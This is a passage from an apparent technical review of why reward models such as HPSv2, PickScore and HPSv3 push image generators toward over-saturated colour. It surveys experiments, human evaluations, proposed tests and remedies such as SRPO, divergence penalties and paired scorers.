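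Several studies come close to isolating the effect of brightness or colour. *AesDistill* (2026) describes a model that retouches the colours of photographs. Retouching raised the score from the aesthetic predictor NIMA for 74 per cent of 500 photographs in one collection and 76 per cent of 2,286 in another, with average gains of 0.12 and 0.08 points. Colour edits can therefore change an aesthetic score, but each photograph got its own mixture of changes, so the gains may not have come from added saturation. On average, four image-editing models also outscored the best human retoucher in all 12 aesthetic comparisons. The models may have retouched the photographs better, or the scorers may give higher scores to the look that such models produce.

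*Language-based Image Colorization* (2025) includes an example of how CLIP scores colour before any preference training. Among several coloured versions of the same grey picture, CLIP's text-matching score was highest for an over-saturated one and lower for two that looked more natural. One example can't establish a pattern, but it hints that PickScore and HPSv2 could have inherited a leaning towards saturated colour from CLIP.

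Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Lost in Read-out*. They asked five current vision-language models about the quality of photographs and measured how strongly each model favoured the word "good" over "poor". They calculated partial correlations, which show whether a model favours colourful photographs among those that people rated equally good. As a control, they fitted a simple linear formula to each model's internal state, using human ratings of 2,000 photographs. The table gives the range across the five models on 2,015 other photographs.

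| Image property | Model's own answer | Formula fitted to human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Colourfulness | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Brightness | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Contrast | −0.08 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.21 |

Colourfulness had more weight in all five models' answers than in the fitted formula, while brightness and contrast had less. On a second set of photographs, the correlations with colourfulness were larger, at 0.26 to 0.35 for the answers and 0.11 to 0.22 for the formula. A model can overweight brightness or colour without overweighting the other, so the two need separate tests.

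These are correlations across different photographs, so colourful subjects, rather than colour itself, could still be responsible. Li and colleagues had also planned to test only for a link with the LAION predictor's scores, and noticed the colour pattern after calculating the results. But the pattern held for every model on both sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Four of the five models belong to the Qwen family, and HPSv3 is built on an older Qwen model. A scorer built on such a model might favour colour before any training on preference labels.

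Newer scorers do react strongly to exposure. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 contest photographs that deliberately used unconventional effects such as grain, blur or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, and about 8 points higher when the photograph had extreme exposure, even though the prompt asked for the unconventional style. But the two pictures in each pair were different images and may have differed in other ways too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to exposure.

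*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language judges, groups edits to brightness, contrast, colour, gamma, automatic contrast and colour temperature into one "photometric" category. A judge's response to the whole category therefore wouldn't show whether saturation caused it.

### The decisive experiment

People and scorers need to judge the same edited pictures to settle whether scorers reward more colour than people like. The experimenter would start with real photographs and images from current generators, including portraits, landscapes, night scenes and pictures with muted colours. In one set of copies, the experimenter would multiply chroma by factors from about 0.4 to 2.2 while keeping lightness and hue constant. In separate sets, they would change the lightness and the contrast of the whole picture.

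Each copy also needs a record of how many pixels reached the limits of the display, because lost detail in a red jacket, for example, could produce a false peak in a saturation test. A similar false peak appeared in the skin-tone audit, which also stretched and narrowed people's torsos. Three of the four scorers produced a clear inverted U, but the scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no relation to body width (0.004).

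People would judge the copies both one at a time and side by side, because side-by-side choices may exaggerate the appeal of strong colour. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 55 per cent preference between two neighbouring levels requires about 800 choices. With eight levels, each type of picture would need roughly 5,500 choices.

The main result would be where each curve peaks. If three evenly spaced levels around the top have scores s₋, s₀ and s₊, and h is the distance between levels, a parabola through them peaks at

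x* = x₀ + h × (s₊ − s₋) / [2 × (2s₀ − s₊ − s₋)]

In an invented example, people rate chroma multipliers of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 at 3.8, 4.0 and 3.8, and a scorer gives them 0.270, 0.274 and 0.276. People's ratings peak at 1.2, and the scorer's extrapolated peak is at about 1.5. Multiplying every score by 100 would not move either peak, so comparing peaks avoids the confusion caused by HPSv2's narrow range. Because the scorer's peak lies beyond the last level tested, the experimenter would need to test higher levels to confirm that the score falls.

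The scorers' original backbones, such as CLIP and Qwen2-VL before preference training, should score the same files, because different results would point to different explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The scorer peaks where people do, and its backbone doesn't | It learned people's taste, including the limit |
| The scorer agrees with people up to their peak, then keeps rising | It learned the taste without the limit |
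| The backbone already has the same curve as the scorer | The leaning came before the preference labels |
| Scorers peak at very different levels on the same pictures | Each scorer has its own leaning |
| The scorer peaks where people do, but generators trained on it go further | The optimiser is responsible |

Parraga and colleagues already have crowd ratings for their edited nature pictures and a record of the students' edits, some of which may have changed only lightness, contrast or colour. Running PickScore, HPSv3 and the LAION predictor on any copies edited only in those ways, and on their originals, would give a first comparison with human ratings without recruiting anyone.

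## Whether people like the highest-scoring images, and which remedies help

If a scorer had copied human taste exactly, people would like the pictures that maximise its score. Two teams tested this by training image generators to score highly and then asking people to judge the results. Attempts to fix the colours provide separate evidence, because if changing one part of the training makes the pictures look normal again, that part probably contributed to the problem. However, most remedies change several things at once.

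### People's ratings of five trained versions of FLUX

Shen and colleagues at Tencent trained FLUX.1-dev in five ways, with HPSv2.1 as the scorer. Four of the methods train the model to raise the score: ReFL, a version of DRaFT, the GRPO method from *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and the team's own Direct-Align, which adds known noise to a finished picture. The fifth, SRPO, trains the same way as Direct-Align but rewards the difference between two scores.

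Ten trained annotators and three experts then evaluated pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators for each prompt. They graded fit to the prompt, realism, detail and aesthetics as fail, pass, good or excellent. The table shows the percentage of excellent grades.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
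| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

All four methods that only raised the score ended with fewer excellent grades overall than the original. DanceGRPO raised the average score by 0.008. HPSv2 multiplies score gaps by 100 when it predicts choices, so this gap gives the trained version a predicted 69 per cent chance of beating the original. But its share of excellent grades fell from 5.3 to 3.7 per cent.

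That fall could be partly or wholly due to chance. If all 2,500 grades for each version were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 percentage points, and a fall of 1.6 would be convincing. If the five annotators always agreed about a picture, there would effectively be only 500 independent grades, and the standard error would be 1.3. The share of excellent grades also misses other improvements, such as a failed picture becoming passable. It is safer to conclude that annotators did not see the improvement that the score predicted.

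SRPO's pictures got the same HPSv2.1 score as the original's but more than five times as many excellent grades, a difference much too large to be chance. Average PickScores were also nearly identical for Direct-Align (23.03) and SRPO (23.04), although annotators graded 3.9 per cent of Direct-Align's pictures excellent and 29.4 per cent of SRPO's.

The team was evaluating its own method, and none of the criteria measures colour separately. The team faults DanceGRPO's pictures for a glossy look and bright highlights along edges, which are only loosely related to saturation.

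### A second test, with PickScore

Ba and colleagues trained another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, on PickScore and separately on HP, their scorer that ignores the prompt. The PickScore-trained version averaged 22.72 on PickScore, and the HP-trained version averaged 22.23. By PickScore's formula, people should choose the PickScore-trained version 62 per cent of the time. When ten annotators compared the two for 300 prompts, they chose the HP-trained version 62 per cent of the time. PickScore's prediction of which version people would prefer was therefore wrong, though the averages may come from different prompts and the matching percentages are a coincidence.

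It is less clear whether training on PickScore made the generator worse, because the study didn't compare the PickScore version directly with the untrained generator. The Bradley–Terry model allows an indirect estimate from how each did against a third version. The HP version beat the untrained generator 70.9 per cent of the time and the PickScore version 61.7 per cent of the time, which implies that the PickScore version would beat the untrained generator 60 per cent of the time. Another version, trained on HP combined with another of the team's scores, beat the untrained generator 67.3 per cent of the time and the PickScore version 71.4 per cent of the time, which implies a figure of 45 per cent. PickScore itself predicts 66 per cent.

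The same experiment included an automatic test of colour, the part of GenEval that checks whether an object has the colour the prompt asked for. The untrained generator got 80 per cent right, and training on HPSv2 or ImageReward changed this by at most one point. Training on PickScore lowered it to 74 per cent, and lowered accuracy from 55 to 48 per cent when the prompt gave two objects different colours. This test doesn't measure vividness, and Ba and colleagues judged the distorted colours they describe by eye. Still, scorers that all learned from human choices affected colour accuracy differently, as we would expect if each has its own leanings.

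### Better generators have more to lose

Training on HPS scores seems to help weak generators and harm strong ones. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX and an early version of Stable Diffusion on HPSv2.1 and tested them on GenEval. In their study of reward hacking, Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro on HPS and used GPT-4o to rate the realism of the pictures.

| Generator trained on HPS | Measure | Before | After |
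|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| FLUX | GenEval | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | Realism | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters | Realism | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Ba and colleagues similarly argue that older scorers can improve Stable Diffusion 1.5 but may degrade version 3.5. A likely reason is that the older scorers were trained mostly on comparisons between images from older generators. A poor generator improves by imitating the winning images. A good generator may already make better images than those, so the scorer pushes it toward kinds of images that were rare in the scorer's training data.

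The inverted U found in the laboratory would produce the same pattern for colour. Stronger colours would improve images from a generator whose output is dull and spoil images from one already near the peak. But neither measure in the table isolates colour, and a larger network may just be better at finding a scorer's weaknesses.

### Which rewards produced garish colour

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on the same data for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. They stopped plotting the HPS run after 1,200 steps because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

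With HPS, the generator produced vibrant backgrounds and then over-saturated, unrealistic pictures. Adding the detector didn't fix this. With the detector or the prompt-matching model alone, the generator made simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. The researchers judged the colours by eye, but the comparison supports the objection that the reward has to push the optimiser towards garish pictures. If reinforcement learning always made pictures garish, the other two rewards should have led to garish pictures too.

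Janus-Pro generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text, and has no denoising steps. Its saturated colours therefore cannot come from enlarged velocities or from training concentrated on the last denoising steps, though either could still add to the problem in diffusion and flow models.

Every reward produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. To test whether scorers detect these faults, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artefacts. Among the existing scorers, ImageReward gave the clean picture the higher score most often, in 68 per cent of pairs with ties counted as half. HPS reached 53 per cent and the LAION predictor 42 per cent, so neither steered the generator away from these faults.

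The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of its two possible answers, the reward is

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

An automatic procedure refined the question by repeatedly showing a language model some of the pictures the current wording had misjudged, asking it to rewrite the question, and keeping the versions that worked best. It used only about 200 labelled pictures. The new reward scored the clean picture higher in 80 per cent of the test pairs.

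When the team added it to HPS, the larger Janus-Pro's realism rating rose from 0.47 to 0.66, and the colours looked more balanced. Its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, which Hong and colleagues consider an expected result of less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o, which gave both ratings, scores over-saturated pictures higher for aesthetics but lower for realism. The study therefore can't establish which version people would prefer.

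Qwen2.5-VL may have improved the colours by treating garish colour as an artefact, since the final question mentions irregular lighting. But adding a second reward also makes the generator less responsive to HPS, which could have reduced the saturation even if Qwen2.5-VL did not penalise garish colour. In that case, the remedy would work whether HPS learned its preference for saturated colour from people or from some accident of its training data.

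### The "AI look" before any preference training

Developers call the problem the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Colour and light are recurring complaints. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, promised no "blown-out highlights" when it released FLUX.1 Krea in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. Krea had blamed soft textures and "excessive contrast" for the look when it announced an earlier model, as quoted in Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*.

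These companies are promoting their own alternatives, but one of their claims bears on human taste. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company says that the model avoids over-saturated textures and that in human preference tests it beat earlier open models and matched the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro], but it gives no figures. If the claim is right, a generator can do well with people without the over-saturated look, though many other things about this model changed too.

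Krea attributes part of the problem to averaging. The company argues that a person who likes high fashion photography and one who likes minimalist drawings would each be easy to please separately, but a model trained on both people's choices satisfies neither. If so, a scorer can inherit its raters' preferences accurately and still favour a look that none of them would have chosen.

In May, Krea (2026) presented its newer model, Krea 2, as its first foundation model built completely from scratch. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes high saturation as prevalent in checkpoints from before supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning come after fine-tuning, so neither can have caused this saturation.

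The usual indirect causes also look unlikely. The team kept AI-generated pictures out of its main training data, so the model wasn't copying the colours of older generators. It used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, not to give high-scoring ones extra weight. Classifier-free guidance is a plausible cause, because it can over-saturate pictures without any scorer. The team reports that reinforcement learning quickly brought unguided pictures much closer to guided ones, so the model probably depended on guidance for good results before that stage. But the team doesn't say what caused the saturation.

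Fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked, highly aesthetic pictures reduced the model's oversaturation. The people who chose those pictures evidently didn't want colours as strong as the model was producing. This weakens the view that an inherited human taste fully explains garish pictures, because in this case the saturation came before any preference training, and training on pictures that people chose reduced it.

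### Subtracting one score from another

SRPO, the method that did so well with the Tencent annotators, scores each picture twice. It adds a wanted description to the prompt, such as "realistic", to get the text embedding C₁, and an unwanted one to get C₂. If x is the picture's embedding, the reward is

r = x · C₁ − x · C₂ = x · (C₁ − C₂)

Anything that raises both scores equally leaves the reward unchanged, because the reward is the difference between them. In an invented example, a picture scores 0.300 as a realistic photo and 0.280 as a computer rendering, so its reward is 0.020. If stronger colour adds 0.010 to both scores, the reward stays the same, although the ordinary score goes up. If it instead adds 0.006 to the first score and 0.012 to the second, the reward falls to 0.014, and training will make the colours weaker.

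The second case shows that SRPO can add a preference for whatever separates the two descriptions, as well as remove a leaning. With "realistic" as the wanted description, the generator learns to make images that look less like computer graphics, and realism was one of the things the annotators graded. The rise in excellent ratings from 3.9 to 29.4 per cent may therefore come partly from this added preference and partly from cancelling the old leaning.

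A run that rewarded only the wanted description would separate the two effects. Shen and colleagues write that such a reward keeps the scorer's original biases, but they didn't include such a run in the human evaluation. They did test whether asking for realism was enough, by adding realism-related words to 200 photographic prompts for the original FLUX.1-dev. SRPO's pictures still had much better lighting and realism.

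SRPO's success supports the two views that the scorer is at fault. Direct-Align and SRPO share a training method and a scorer, so the reward formula probably explains most of the difference between them, but SRPO also trained for only 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for Direct-Align. Shorter training alone would give the pictures less time to deteriorate, but it wouldn't explain why they became so much better than the original model's.

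SRPO can't show where a scorer's bias came from, because the subtraction works equally well whether the source is raters' taste, the CLIP backbone or the training pictures. SRPO produced pictures of comparable visual quality with PickScore and HPSv2.1. Training directly on these two scorers seems to push colour in different directions, so the similar quality would make sense if the subtraction removes each scorer's bias. Plain CLIP gave a smaller improvement, so preference training had taught the other two something useful as well.

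The team also used the method to control colour, making a generator's pictures lighter or darker with descriptions of brightness. How well this works depends on whether the scorer learned the words in training. "Painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training prompts, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts.

One newer aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so the researchers could not change the text. They instead compared each picture's score with that of a slightly noisy copy, and report that this also reduced reward hacking. The picture and its copy have nearly the same colours, so a bias that depends only on overall colour should mostly cancel out.

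### Pairing scorers with opposite leanings

Xue and colleagues found that training on HPSv2.1 alone gave pictures an unnatural, "oily" look, and that adding CLIP's text-matching score kept them more realistic. The two scores have different ranges, so the team calculated a GRPO advantage for each and then added the advantages. The table shows the effect on FLUX.

| Training of FLUX | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
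|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

The Tencent team interprets this pairing as offsetting HPSv2.1's bias towards over-saturation with CLIP's bias towards underexposure. Xue and colleagues don't describe it that way or report any colour measurements. If the interpretation is right, it supports the view that each scorer has its own colour bias. Hong and colleagues' results are compatible with the interpretation. They paired HPS with an object detector, which there is no obvious reason to expect would score dark or muted pictures higher, and the over-saturation remained.

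However, adding CLIP also reduced the gain in HPSv2.1 score from 0.068 to 0.039, which is 57 per cent of the gain from training on HPSv2.1 alone. The pictures may look less oily only because the generator moved less far in the direction HPSv2.1 rewards. Stopping the HPSv2.1-only run when its score reaches 0.343 and comparing its colours with those of the paired run would test this. If the colours match, CLIP's own leaning contributed nothing.

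Even scorers with opposite leanings rarely cancel exactly. If one extra step of saturation raises the HPSv2.1 part of the advantage by 0.3 and lowers the CLIP part by 0.1, training still favours saturation, only less strongly. Guo and colleagues reported "hyper-saturated" DanceFlux pictures from this combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIP. The nine-scorer ensemble had a similar limit, because averaging does not remove leanings that scorers share. Shen and colleagues argue that pairing scorers generally changes the size of the rewards without correcting their direction.

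### Penalties for moving away from the original

A common safeguard is to charge the generator for changing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, in which training maximises

average score − β × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers use the penalty to keep outputs similar to those the scorer learned from.

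If training reaches the best possible result, a picture's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant. As a simple case, suppose the average chroma of each picture from the original generator follows a normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, and the score rises by 0.02 for each unit of chroma. Training then raises the mean by 0.02 × 10² / β, or 2/β.

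| β | New mean chroma |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 60 |

A higher β reduces the drift but never reverses it, and it reduces useful improvements by the same rule. A penalty of this kind would therefore help whichever view is correct. The score the generator loses when a penalty restores normal colours is more informative. A large loss means the scorer was rewarding the strong colour, while a very small one means the extra colour was mostly a side effect of training, as Pan and colleagues found for contrast.

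Xue and colleagues trained with and without the divergence penalty, found little difference in performance and left it out, though their penalty may have been too weak to matter. Their choice to start all pictures for one prompt from the same noise seems to have mattered more. They made it because different starting noise always led to reward hacking when they trained video generators. The scorer was presumably the same either way, so this supports the optimiser view, at least for video.

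Krea's report describes another way preference training can cause damage that no scorer rewards. Under DPO, a generator can widen the gap in log-likelihood between the preferred and rejected pictures by making both less likely. If the log-likelihood of the preferred picture falls by 1 and that of the rejected one by 3, the gap widens by 2, even though the generator has become worse at making the picture people preferred. Lee and colleagues observed this with several mixtures of preference data and blame it for fine-grained artefacts late in training. They added a term to the loss to limit it. They describe problems with texture rather than colour, but the same mechanism could let colour drift too.

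Another option is to train the generator with real photographs. Shen and colleagues did this in one version of SRPO, replacing the generated pictures used in training, and the results became still more realistic. Photographs probably keep colours within a natural range, but using them also changes lighting, texture and composition. The improvement could equally have come from removing the generator's own earlier pictures, which may have been reinforcing its tendencies, or from the scorer doing less harm when applied to real scenes.

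Changing how the score is applied can also help, even with the same scorer. Two examples described earlier are the win rates in Pref-GRPO and the damping of reward guidance. They support the optimiser view more directly than a general penalty does.

### Retraining the scorer on better pictures

If garish pictures win because the scorer has seen too few good modern ones, new training data should help. Ba and colleagues start from a fault they see in CLIP-based scorers. For a short prompt, a rich and detailed picture can score lower than a plain one because it contains much that the prompt doesn't mention. They approximate CLIP's score as

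score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

where I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v) the amount in the picture, and I(v; t) the amount they share. If the text contains 4 units, a picture with exactly those 4 scores 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. A picture that adds 12 units of atmosphere and texture scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, although it includes everything in the prompt.

Their ICT score removes this penalty by giving full marks to any picture that matches the prompt well enough, regardless of extra detail. The HP score then ranks pictures by looks alone. To train both, the researchers had language models expand 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic and used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to make a picture from each expanded prompt. They ranked each new picture above both the winner and the loser of the original human comparison.

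That top place was not based on human votes. HP scores the new picture above the old winner 100 per cent of the time, but it may have learned to recognise the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The user study is better evidence. Annotators preferred the generator trained on HP to the untrained one 70.9 per cent of the time, and the one trained on ICT alone 56.2 per cent of the time.

The older scorers' bias against detail also looks smaller than the argument suggests. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo received expanded prompts, CLIP's average score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, but PickScore's fell only from 22.034 to 22.012. By PickScore's formula, that gives the more detailed picture a 49.5 per cent chance of being preferred, which is almost even. Preference training may already have removed most of CLIP's bias.

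HP's success supports the idea that limits in a scorer's training data cause some of the harm. This is compatible with inheritance, because a scorer can learn people's taste correctly from old pictures and then misjudge new ones. But the remedy changed the labels, the pictures and the training objective together, and it targeted detail, so we can't conclude from it that better data would correct a taste for saturation.

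HPSv3 is a more direct attempt to update human preference data, with real photographs and newer generators among its sources. Retraining worked by the measures Ma and colleagues report. The model predicts 76.9 per cent of choices on its own test set and 72.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic's, and it ranks generators almost as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

But high accuracy on existing pictures doesn't make a scorer safe to maximise. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, HPSv3 scored against requests for unconventional pictures more often than any of the older scorers. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in one example, HPSv3 gave a colour picture a higher score than a black-and-white one, even though the prompt asked for black and white. When the researchers used HPSv3 to train a generator's sampling settings, the trained system picked up the same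 behaviour. They hypothesise that HPSv3 is biased.

They suggest having a vision-language model first check whether each picture follows the prompt, then using HPSv3 only to compare the looks of those that pass. This would reject a colour picture when the user asked for black and white. It would not help when the prompt leaves colour open, because an over-saturated beach would pass the check as easily as a natural one.
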